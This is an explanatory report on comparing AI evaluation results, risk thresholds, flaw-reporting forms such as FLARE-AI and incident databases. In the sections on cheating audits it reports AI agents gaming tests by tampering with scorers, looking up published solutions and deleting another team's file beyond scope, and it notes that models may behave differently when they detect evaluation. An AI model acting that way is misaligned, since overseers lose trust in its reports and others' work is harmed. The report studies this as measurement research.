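ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments. ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. Someone who saw only the 100% and the 79% would rank OpenAI's model first, even though Anthropic's scored higher on the standard setup.

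A converter cannot turn a result of 100% into one of 70.3%. The schema can store both results, but the validator might well flag them as likely duplicates because they share a model, a benchmark, a metric and probably an evaluator. A reader would have to look for the difference in the settings or additional details, which the contributor may not have filled in.

Differences of this kind are common with agents, which need a scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. Batzner and colleagues report scores on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research:

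| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 42.2% | 77.8% |
| CORE-Agent | 51.1% | 42.2% |

The newer model is far better than the older one with one scaffold and worse with the other. A record that gives only the model and the score would be accurate but nearly useless for choosing between the models.

The best-known older case is LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 on the general knowledge test MMLU with HELM and 48.8 with lm-eval-harness. In 2023, Hugging Face researchers traced the gap to the harnesses after a long investigation. *Every Eval Ever* records the harness beside each score, but a reader would still have to work out how the harnesses differed and which score to use.

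The schema itself has some ambiguities. EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, from the group behind the project, listed 79 open comments and no resolved ones in July 2026. One commenter pointed out that HELM's "mean win rate", which summarises many benchmarks, has the same structure as the score for a single benchmark, so the commenter's software had to rely on guesswork to tell them apart. Contributors who hadn't used a standard harness had filled in the harness field in many different ways. A disagreement about the field for the evaluator's relationship to the developer was also unresolved. The long list is partly a good sign, since people found some of these problems by trying to use the data.

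### Adoption since launch

Far more people are likely to see results on Hugging Face's model pages than in a research database. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) describes a feature, launched in the same month as *Every Eval Ever*, that collects scores from model pages and displays them on a leaderboard for each benchmark. Each benchmark has a file, based on Inspect AI's format, that describes how to run it.

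Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* requires only the dataset, the task and the value for each score. Details of the setup, such as "no-tools", go in an optional free-text note. There is no field for the unit, and the documentation's examples include a value of 20.90 for one benchmark and 0.412 for another. The second is presumably 41.2%, but software can't determine that from the file.

Contributors can now use a converter to send results from Every Eval Ever to Hugging Face. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains that the converter copies the dataset, task, score and date, and adds a link to the full record. It doesn't copy the temperature or the harness, but readers can follow the link to find whatever the record has about them. Before posting, the converter checks for existing scores and flags any that conflict. It leaves out models that have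 no page on Hugging Face, including most closed models, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading ones.

The converter supports four benchmarks, MMLU-Pro, GPQA, HLE and GSM8K, which all test knowledge or reasoning. OpenEvals' *Official Benchmarks Leaderboard 2026* has a wider range but isn't much better for safety. It combines 11 official Hugging Face benchmarks under maths, knowledge, coding, vision, agents and language. Heron's fraud result wouldn't fit any of these benchmarks or categories.

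The two systems also use "verified" differently. On Hugging Face, a verified score comes from a test run with Inspect AI on Hugging Face's own computing service. EvalEval Coalition's *Get a verified checkmark* offers the mark for results that an organisation submits through its own account. If Northlake submitted its own score for Heron, the score could get the EvalEval checkmark without anyone else checking it. Developers can also hide results on their Hugging Face pages or block submissions from outsiders. In *Every Eval Ever*, a developer who objects to a result can ask for a note on the record, but the record stays.

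There is little sign that leading developers submit their own results to *Every Eval Ever*. In the May data, Google DeepMind is listed as the source of 108 of roughly 229,000 runs, and OpenAI and Anthropic aren't listed. A volunteer may have copied those 108 from published figures. EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, which covers a later and smaller selection of results, classes 8% of them as first-party. First-party means only that the developer ran the test, and anyone could have submitted the score. The coalition's call for developers to submit through their own accounts doesn't name any that have done so.

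Other groups are working on the same problem. OpenEval has its own shared schema, built around individual test questions instead of whole runs. Batzner and colleagues are already working with two similar projects to add those projects' results to the collection, which should reduce duplication.

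## Comparing safety tests and risk thresholds between developers

Suppose Northlake and a rival both publish their fraud results in the Every Eval Ever schema, with every required field filled in. Northlake reports that Heron helped with 4% of requests, and the rival reports 34% for its own chatbot. Heron looks far safer. But the rival's testers may have tried each request ten times and counted any success. If a chatbot has a 4% chance of giving in on each attempt, its chance of giving in at least once in ten attempts is

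1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 34%

So the two chatbots could be equally safe, but the calculation assumes that every attempt on every request has the same independent chance of success. If Heron always helps with the same 8 requests and never with the other 192, ten attempts would still give 4%. A bank can't convert one figure into the other without the individual results, even if it knows about the ten attempts.

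### Tasks, effort and safeguards

A small change to a task can hide a real difference between models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to solve laboratory problems. OpenAI's report on its o3 model used a version in which the model picks the one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must pick every correct answer.

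| Version | o1 (older model) | o3 (newer model) |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one correct answer | 59% | 59% |
| Pick every correct answer | 35% | 44% |

The first row shows no gain in virology knowledge from the older model to the newer one, possibly because scores on the easier version had reached their ceiling. The two versions also had slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole change.

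Test results also depend on how much effort evaluators put into elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do by improving the prompts, adding tools or allowing more computing time. A low score on a bioweapons test may mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that the testers gave up early.

Results with Heron's filter on and off are useful for different decisions. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for more testing of whole applications, since users encounter the risks there. A government worried about a stolen model would care more about the score without the filter.

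### Biology thresholds side by side

Developers use such tests to judge whether a model has reached a risk threshold, a level of capability that calls for stronger safeguards. The table paraphrases three companies' thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. Companies revise these definitions often, so each row has a date.

| Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
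| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making known weapons | Significant help in making novel weapons | As applied to Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 |
| OpenAI | Meaningful help for novices in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or making a threat from start to finish without human help | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 |
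| Google DeepMind | Help for attackers with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | No second level | Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 |

The three lower thresholds look similar but aren't equivalent. Google's definition concerns the attacker's resources, while the other two concern the attacker's training, so a skilled biologist with little money would fit Google's definition but not the others. OpenAI's threshold uses 2021 as its baseline, so a model could reach it without being more useful than its current competitors. Google's threshold also depends on expected harm, which depends on how many people would try an attack and how often they would succeed. One company could therefore correctly report that its model had crossed its threshold while another correctly reported that an equally capable model hadn't.

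None of these definitions contains a test score. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) asks Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. Numbers would make it easier to check whether a company had kept to its own policy. They would help compare companies only if the tests also matched, because 50% on the easier virology test is a much weaker result than 50% on the harder one.

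The tests behind the thresholds also cover different risks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for biological risks but not chemical ones.

### What STREAM requires

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer should report about each biology or chemistry benchmark. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard's 28 criteria cover the threat, how the test was built and graded, elicitation, results, comparison with humans or another baseline, and interpretation. A report gets 1 point for fully satisfying a criterion, half a point for meeting only its minimum, and nothing otherwise. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so no test has to meet all 28.

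Several criteria deal directly with the problems above:

- The report must identify any change to the test designer's recommended method. For full credit it also has to justify the change.
- It must list the safeguards that were active and disclose any attempts to get round them. Full credit requires an account of how hard the testers tried, for example in hours.
- It must describe the prompts, tools and sampling methods. Full credit requires much more detail, including limits on computing time.
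- It must explain whether a score is strong evidence for or against a dangerous capability. For full credit, it gives the score ranges and states whether the developer chose them before the test.

If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body and include that body's statement in the report.

The criterion on safeguards matters partly because readers can't assume whether safeguards raise or lower a score. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 scored higher on two biology and chemistry tests with its safeguards than without them, perhaps because the training that removed refusals also damaged the model.

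STREAM grades only how tests are reported, so a developer could run a poor test, describe it perfectly and get full marks. McCaslin and colleagues therefore warn against using the grades to judge whether a model is safe. If two reports both follow STREAM, a person can compare them more easily, but comparing them with software would still be difficult because the answers are mostly prose.

Reed and colleagues, all three of whom helped write the standard, applied it to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They graded each test separately. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. For their best-documented tests, the Claude report at least partly met 11 of 23 and the Gemini report 5 of 19.

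The companies often left out different information. For the virology test, Google's report included confidence intervals but no scores from human experts, while the other two reports included the human scores but no labelled confidence intervals. When Reed and colleagues took the best example of each practice from any report, they found that 16 of 23 criteria were at least partly met. A shared checklist could probably recover much of the missing information with little effort, since at least one company was already willing to publish it.

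None of the three reports included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or the results that would have changed its conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that security and commercial secrecy may explain some of these gaps. The reports were among the most detailed of their time, spring 2025, so the grades may be too generous for the industry in that period. They may also be too harsh for more recent reports.

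### Gaps in public results

*Evaluation Cards*, from June 2026, covers far more results in much less depth. It combines test records from Every Eval Ever with descriptions of benchmarks and models, and standardises names so that "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4" lead to the same entry. The project team chose the fields from a review of 52 papers, then interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists about what they needed.

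Each score has a path that shows what it measures. For example, the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH leads to its accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, as reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The system then calculates four signals:

- **Reproducibility:** whether the record includes the temperature and token limit. For agents it also checks for the harness, the plan of the evaluation and its limits.
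- **Completeness:** how much of a 28-field description of the benchmark is available.
- **Provenance:** whether the developer or somebody else reported the score, and what risks relate to the benchmark.
- **Comparability:** whether reports for the same model and metric differ by more than 5%, and which settings differ.

Readers can see these as technical details or in plain language. The cards don't give an overall grade.

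The project applied the signals to about 102,000 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. At least one basic reproducibility field was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The median benchmark's description was only 10.7% complete. In 180 cases where both a developer and an outsider reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers supplied none of the basic fields, and the outsiders supplied 16.6% on average.

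Several reasoning models don't let users choose a temperature, so a blank temperature field isn't always an omission. For agents, though, the evaluation plan and limits were always missing, which makes it very hard to judge how much effort went into a test.

Comparison was rarely possible because 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups. That threshold is the same for every benchmark and does not account for chance, so some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs on small tests. Even so, a single published score is weak evidence of what another tester would find.

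### Guidance from government institutes

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises outside evaluators on both running and reporting tests. The network has ten members, including the UK, the US, the EU, Japan and Kenya, and completed the document in July.

For comparability, it advises evaluators to always score every model's answers by the same rules. Whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn. To compare how two models respond to one prompt, they have to keep it fixed, but to find the most each model can do, they may need a different prompt for each. Both approaches are fair but can rank the models differently, so the record has to include the test's aim.

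The document also warns against improving prompts on the same questions that produce the final score. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final test. Holding back so few questions can make the final score less precise. A set of 200 questions might leave 50 for the final test, and a score of 50% would then have a 95% confidence interval of about 14 points either way.

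Evaluators should record the safeguards, the hosting service, the reasoning effort and the version of the code, and keep complete logs from the model and any automated grader. Public results lack these details, among others.

The guidance covers automated capability tests but not refusal tests, agents or measurements of how a model tends to behave, so Heron's fraud test falls outside it. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network will next focus particularly on agents.

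ISED's companion post has a broader scope and lists the minimum to share about a test: its purpose, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result, and any conflict of interest. If the questions are too dangerous to publish, evaluators can explain how they made and checked them, and perhaps add invented examples. Readers then have some basis for judging a private test, though they still have to trust the evaluator's description.

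### One tester for every model

Three audits of Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, show that separate testers can report very different rates of cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that NIST found cheating in 0.3% of its logs and that another study found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis tested 22 models and found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs.

The audits used different models and conditions, and a cheating rate also depends on whether it is calculated from all runs or only from passes. In Kouremetis's tests, models passed 41.5% of the time on average, and 26.1% of the time without cheating. The 15.4-point difference means that successful cheating occurred in about 15% of all runs, or 37% of passes. Stricter instructions in the prompt reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more.

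Testers also define cheating differently. UK AISI counts actions that go outside a task's scope or break an explicit rule, and treats its rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. Gray Swan, a security company, uses a wider definition that includes tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one example, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a file that another team was using.

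A single tester can remove most of these differences. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, tests models on the same 25 cheating scenarios and averages the results. According to Faisal, the scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. The table includes three results from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

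| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX's AI division | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Differences in definition can't explain this range, nor can chance explain most of it. Google's models alone run from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a buyer should compare models instead of companies.

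Models with the same average score can still behave differently. A model that always cheats in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others scores 4%, and so does a model that cheats 4% of the time in every scenario. The first might be safe for a business that never gives it that kind of task, but the buyer would need the results for each scenario to know that.

Gray Swan states its units clearly. In its test of safeguards against chemical misuse, for instance, it reports the chance that a single attempt breaks them, which is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. The bank could easily have compared Heron with its rival if both their results had come from a test like this.

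### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the common measure.

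It is unclear whether perplexity measures what a safety comparison needs, though it is easy to calculate and needs no grader. Companies would have to agree on the text and on whether to calculate the score per token or per word, but they could settle both.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. A limit based on it would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. That training can make a model much better at tasks such as programming but no better at predicting text, so a company could stay under the limit while its models became more dangerous.

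Kaplan also objected that the measure is easy to game. A company near a limit would want a worse score, so it might train a model to predict the chosen text slightly less well while keeping its useful abilities. Outside testers could catch some of this by using texts the company hadn't seen, but that wouldn't fix the first objection. Perplexity might work as one measure among several. If a limit were based on perplexity alone, companies would have comparable numbers, but those numbers could miss the abilities the limit was meant to control.

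### Training to the test and shared blind spots

Any uniform test gives developers a common target. If the questions are public, a model may learn the answers in training, and an agent with internet access may look them up. In Kouremetis's tests, cheating, which included finding published solutions, inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold.

Gray Swan keeps its questions private to stop developers from training on the exact questions, but developers can still write similar scenarios and train on those. This does some good if the model becomes more honest in general, but the model may only learn to recognise this kind of test, which would raise its score without improving its behaviour elsewhere. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that models may act differently when they notice signs of an evaluation, and may not mention that they noticed.

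Keeping test questions private also prevents outsiders from checking their quality. STREAM's request for one example question is a sensible compromise, since a single question reveals little. A tester who withholds only some of the questions, as ISED recommends, can compare a model's scores on the public and private questions to see whether it was trained on the public ones.

The virology test is good evidence for the worry about blind spots. If every developer had used only the easier version, their results would have been comparable, but all of them could have missed an improvement like o3's. Letting developers choose their own tests doesn't guarantee variety, however. All three reports that Reed and colleagues examined used some version of this test, so the companies shared some of its weaknesses even though their scores weren't comparable.

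A few common tests, run by an outsider and replaced regularly, would therefore be useful alongside each developer's own. The bank could use the common tests to choose between Heron and its rival, and Northlake's fraud test to look for problems the common tests don't cover.

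## Flaw reports that concern several developers

Unlike a test score, a flaw can belong to many models. Suppose a researcher asks Heron what to do after a toddler swallows shampoo, and Heron gives the number of a poisons helpline that closed two years ago. Two rival chatbots, Plover and Tern, give the same dead number, probably because all three learned it from the same old web pages. As far as anyone knows, the mistake hasn't hurt anybody. The researcher wants all three companies to fix it.

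To report a flaw found in three developers' chatbots, a researcher has to find three reporting channels, check whether each accepts this kind of problem, and describe it three times. Other chatbots that the researcher hasn't tried may have the same flaw, so the number of developers to notify could be much larger. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling in the forms to report one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. They lead the FLARE-AI project, which offers a single form instead.

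The estimate is plausible given the forms that developers actually use. Anthropic's has 5 required fields, Google's has 8 or 9, and OpenAI's form for security flaws has 4, so a researcher reporting to all three would fill in 17 or 18. The researcher might also report the flaw to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps companies coordinate fixes for software flaws, and to MITRE, a US nonprofit that collects cases of attacks on AI systems. Those two reports would bring the total to 45 or 46 fields.

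The helpline mistake also doesn't fit those three developers' forms, which are for security vulnerabilities, because it involves no attacker. OpenAI has a second form, for unwanted content, that might cover it. With other developers, the researcher would have to look for another channel, and developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report.

### The survey of 12 reporting systems

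These field counts come from Longpre and colleagues, who compared 12 reporting systems before designing FLARE-AI. They chose the most prominently discussed systems from developers, security organisations, incident databases and other groups that collect AI flaws, so the survey covers only three developers. Smaller companies may have worse reporting channels or none.

| System | What it accepts | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports |
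|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (through HackerOne) | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| OpenAI (content form) | Safety incidents | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| OpenAI (through Bugcrowd) | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 | No |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Security incidents | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | All incidents | 15 | 53 | No |
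| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Vulnerabilities, hazards | 6 | 13–19 | No |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | Vulnerabilities, hazards, some incidents | 9 | 10 | No |
| AI Incident Database | All of these | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| AIAAIC | All of these | 9 | 10 | No |
| OECD | All of these | 7 | 29 | No |

Longpre and colleagues first compared each system's overall design, such as its scope, taxonomies and sharing policy. They then checked each form against 29 kinds of information, including the time of discovery, the severity and the steps to reproduce the flaw. They counted only information that a form explicitly asks for, not details a reporter might add in a free-text box. The forms date from July 2025 to January 2026 and may have changed since. The OECD entry is a reporting framework that some governments use internally, and it has no public form.

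Coverage ranged from 8 of the 29 kinds of information, on OpenAI's content form, to 21 in the OECD framework. Some of the gaps matter a great deal for repairs. Developers told the researchers they need to know the model's version, how the reporter accessed the model and the reporter's location, but most forms collect only the model's name. If the helpline mistake appears in Heron's app but not when another company's software calls the model directly, the fault may be in the app. Recipients also want to know whether a flaw is already public, since that makes it more urgent, but only CERT/CC and Google ask for this.

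A crosswalk can't reconcile the taxonomies, because they classify different things. Some classify what went wrong, others who was harmed and how, and others what an attacker did. The helpline mistake might be "misinformation" in the first kind and a risk of physical harm in the second, and it doesn't fit in the third. Recipients can't derive one classification from another, so a form that collects only one leaves some of them without the one they need.

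Eight of the 12 systems have some process for sharing reports with other organisations, including three of the four developer forms. Yet Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or pass them to competitors. Sharing may be rare even where policies permit it, but the survey covered only forms and policies, so it couldn't measure how often companies share individual reports. Outsiders also wouldn't see a private exchange between two security teams.

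### The 2025 proposal

FLARE-AI grew out of a proposal from March 2025. The paper behind the proposal has 34 authors from fields including law and computer security, and Longpre and Appel summarise it in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. The paper recommends a standard flaw report that describes the system, the flaw and how to reproduce it. For flaws in a model's answers, the report should also include how often the bad answer appears. Northlake can check whether a fix has worked if the report records that Heron gave the dead number in 14 of 40 conversations, but not if it records only that this sometimes happens.

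The paper also recommends that developers protect researchers who act in good faith. Terms of service often forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, so a researcher could lose an account or face a lawsuit for finding a flaw. Developers would promise not to sue anyone who had followed their rules for research.

The most ambitious recommendation is a Disclosure Coordination Center. It would receive reports and send them to everyone who might need to act, including companies that host a model or build products on it. For sensitive flaws, it would set a delay before publication and handle requests to extend it. This would be a much bigger job than forwarding reports, because its staff would have to decide who is affected and how long the public should wait.

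Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) reported that the group planned to build a prototype website for the standard report and was talking to partners about piloting the centre. The website now exists as FLARE-AI, which relies on established bodies such as CERT/CC for the centre's work.

### Filing a report with FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI opens with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
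2. Could someone with bad intentions use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

If the reporter answers "yes" to the third question, the site stops the normal process and directs them to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending such material can be illegal even as evidence. Some child safety experts had suggested also accepting a second report with the sensitive details removed, so that the developer would still hear about the flaw. FLARE-AI took the more cautious option and blocks these reports entirely.

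The other two answers sort the report into one of four types. A flaw that has done harm is a security incident if someone could exploit it and a real-world incident if not. A flaw that has not done harm is a vulnerability if someone could exploit it and a hazard if not. The helpline mistake is a hazard, so the form leaves out questions about attackers. An accidental data leak could still count as a security incident, because the type depends on whether anyone *could* exploit the flaw.

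The full form has up to 30 fields, but only six pieces of information are mandatory. Once the reporter has chosen the affected systems, the form brings up the developers' policies that the flaw might violate. The researcher's report could look like this:

| Field | Required | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter identifier | Yes | An anonymous code |
| Systems | Yes | Heron 3, Plover 2, Tern 5 |
| Flaw classification | Yes | Misinformation; no harm yet; no malicious use |
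| Description | Yes | Gives the number of a poisons helpline that has closed |
| Impact categories | Yes | Possible physical harm |
| Time | Yes | 2 December 2026, 10:15 |
| Steps to reproduce | No | Ask for a poisons helpline number in a new conversation |
| Statistical metrics | No | Heron 14 of 40, Plover 9 of 40, Tern 22 of 40 |
| Public disclosure | No | Not yet public; reporter plans to publish in 30 days |

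The reporter can download the report in two formats. JSON is a common text format that pairs each field name with a value. Software reads it easily, but a field named "author" could mean the person who wrote the report in one file and the company that built the model in another. JSON-LD (the "LD" stands for "linked data") addresses this by linking each field name to a published definition. FLARE-AI takes general fields, such as the author and description, from Schema.org, a vocabulary that many websites share, and defines AI-specific fields, such as prevalence, in its own vocabulary. The JSON-LD file also contains a plain JSON copy for recipients whose software can't process linked data.

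Even when a field is defined, people can fill it in differently. Two reporters who choose "high" for severity may mean very different things by it. Reporters can also make mistakes. In the sample report in Longpre and colleagues' paper, the system field names GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the description gives results for two other OpenAI models. The report would still reach OpenAI, but anyone searching a database for those two models by the system field would miss it.

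In the last step, routing, FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the systems and the type of flaw, and the reporter chooses among them. Under the design, FLARE-AI then sends the report to each chosen recipient by email or directly to the recipient's software, converting it to the required format where necessary. At present, reporters do this conversion themselves by retyping the same facts into each form.

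The software picks developers from the systems listed in the report, so it can't alert a company whose chatbot the researcher never tried. Identifying such a company takes someone who knows the industry. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* quotes Lauren McIlvenny, an adviser to FLARE-AI, as saying that reporters don't usually check whether other companies' systems share a weakness. CERT/CC's staff can check this.

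### Recipients since the launch

FLARE-AI launched as a public demo on 1 July 2026. Longpre and colleagues' paper describes dozens of developers, agencies and databases as possible recipients of reports, but according to the launch post by Zhu and colleagues, only a few organisations had agreed to receive them directly. For the rest, the site listed suitable recipients and produced a file that the reporter could send to them.

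The post doesn't name those few organisations. Carnegie Mellon University names one destination for reports, VINCE, which is the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate fixes. Specialists there review each report and arrange disclosure with the affected companies if it warrants action. They can also give the flaw a CVE number, the standard identifier for software security flaws. Neither announcement names a developer that accepts reports through FLARE-AI.

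The helpline researcher may therefore gain little for now. In the survey, CERT/CC's form accepted only vulnerabilities, and a wrong phone number probably doesn't count as one. The researcher would have a clear, complete file but would still have to send it to three companies by hand.

Even an established reporting route needs upkeep. CERT Coordination Center's *VINCE-NT Launching Soon* announced that CISA would move to a separate platform in September 2026 and accept reports only there after 17 November. The older VINCE still works for CERT/CC, but a report sent there is no longer enough for someone who wants CISA to act. FLARE-AI would need to connect to the new platform as well.

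### Evidence that it works

So far the evidence concerns the design of the form. The consultation with 49 experts ran from June to August 2025 and included 14 academics and 9 people from AI developers. Most of the organisations represented were in North America or Europe. Some security researchers also used early prototypes to report real flaws they had already found, and commented on the experience.

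These sessions led to changes in the form. Researchers who couldn't identify the exact model had been forced to pick one, so the form gained an "unknown" option. "Policy violations" became "potential policy violations", because the first wording seemed to imply that the reporter had done something wrong. Academics pointed out that flattery by a chatbot may do little harm to one person but a lot across millions of users, so the form now asks about individual and societal severity separately. The sample report in the paper still has only one severity field.

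Reporters asked for a short form and warned that a long one would put people off, while recipients asked for more detail. The six-field core with optional extras is a reasonable compromise, but it may produce many reports that contain only the core. Recipients would then have to ask the reporter for the rest, which they can't do if the reporter left no contact details.

Nobody has yet published data on whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports, quicker sorting or faster repairs. Longpre and colleagues leave this to future research. In a fair trial, two groups of researchers might report the same flaws, one through FLARE-AI and the other through the existing forms, to compare how many affected companies received a usable report from each group. Repair times would be harder to interpret, since they also depend on how difficult a flaw is to fix and how much the company cares.

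### Risks of one report for everyone

A central collection of unfixed flaws would be valuable to criminals. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and their main safeguard is that FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default. A reporter can create and download a report without leaving a copy on the server. FLARE-AI also limits what each recipient sees, so a developer gets the full technical details while an incident database gets only public information.

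The safeguard is incomplete. The paper's appendix describes ways for recipients to search for reports and export them in bulk, which would require somebody to store the reports. Every recipient also keeps its own copy. If each of ten recipients had an independent 1% chance of leaking a report before the fix was ready, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10%.

The risk comes from telling ten organisations, and would be much the same if the researcher had filled in ten forms by hand. But telling only one leaves the others' users exposed. For a dangerous flaw, it may be best to start with CERT/CC and let its staff decide who else needs to know.

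Easy distribution also makes it easy to waste people's time. If 100 poor reports each go to ten recipients, staff have 1,000 to read. *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026) describes machine-generated reports that already overload security teams. Rumman Chowdhury of the AI testing company Humane Intelligence raises the same worry about FLARE-AI in an interview for *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026). Structured fields help recipients filter reports, but a language model can fill them in convincingly. Security researchers in the consultation suggested software that spots reports with similar meanings. A service that keeps no reports has nothing to compare a new one with, so each recipient would probably have to run that check itself.

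Longpre and colleagues also expect machine-readable reports to favour large organisations, which have the resources to connect them to their own systems. The code is free, and delivery by email reduces the disadvantage for small developers. They can read the reports, although their staff may have to copy the details into their own records.

The dispute over what counts as a flaw is harder to settle. FLARE-AI's definition depends on the violation of an "explicit or implicit policy", and companies have different policies. Northlake may treat a wrong helpline number as a safety failure, while Plover's developer treats it as an ordinary factual error. FLARE-AI accepts the report anyway and leaves each company to judge it, which seems right for a reporting tool. Organisations that adopt the code can also replace its taxonomies with their own, but if many do, their reports will need crosswalks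 again.

An earlier trial, at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2024, aimed to settle such disputes in advance. Participants received model cards that stated what a model was for and what was in scope. They had to support their reports with statistics, and an independent panel ruled on disagreements. This works well if the card is specific. The helpline mistake would clearly count as a flaw if the card promised "accurate safety information", but the panel would have to guess if it promised "helpful conversation".

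The US government may choose a definition. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) defines an AI flaw in almost the same words as FLARE-AI, and adds that a flaw need not involve malicious intent or actual harm. The definitions are similar because members of the FLARE-AI group advised on the bill, as Knight reports. The bill would have NIST, the US standards agency, set up a voluntary reporting programme and a national database of flaws. NIST would have to consider machine-readability and compatibility with existing systems, but the bill doesn't prescribe a format.

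A government programme could give flaw reports the authoritative backing that Chowdhury says such schemes need, but it would also create the kind of central collection that FLARE-AI is designed to avoid. The House Science Committee passed the bill in June 2026, according to its *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*. If the bill doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

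## Incident reports to databases, industry exchanges and regulators

Heron's dead helpline number is a flaw. If a parent rings it and a child gets treatment late as a result, that is an incident, which may be reported to public databases, other AI companies and regulators. These recipients count different events as incidents and need different facts about them.

### Public incident databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) and AIAAIC both invite reports from the public and publish the ones they accept. AIAAIC's scope is wider, as its full name covers algorithmic and automation incidents and "controversies" as well as AI incidents. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that looks for incidents in the news. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) explains that the monitor follows reputable outlets, which it identifies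 using a ranking of web traffic.

Totals from these collections can differ even if nobody has made a mistake. Suppose Heron gives the dead number to three families, and 12 newspapers write about two of them. Depending on the unit, that is one fault, two publicised cases, three affected families or 12 articles. If two of the articles leave out the family's name, an editor may not notice that they describe the same case and may enter it twice. The third family's case doesn't appear in a news-based collection unless somebody submits it directly.

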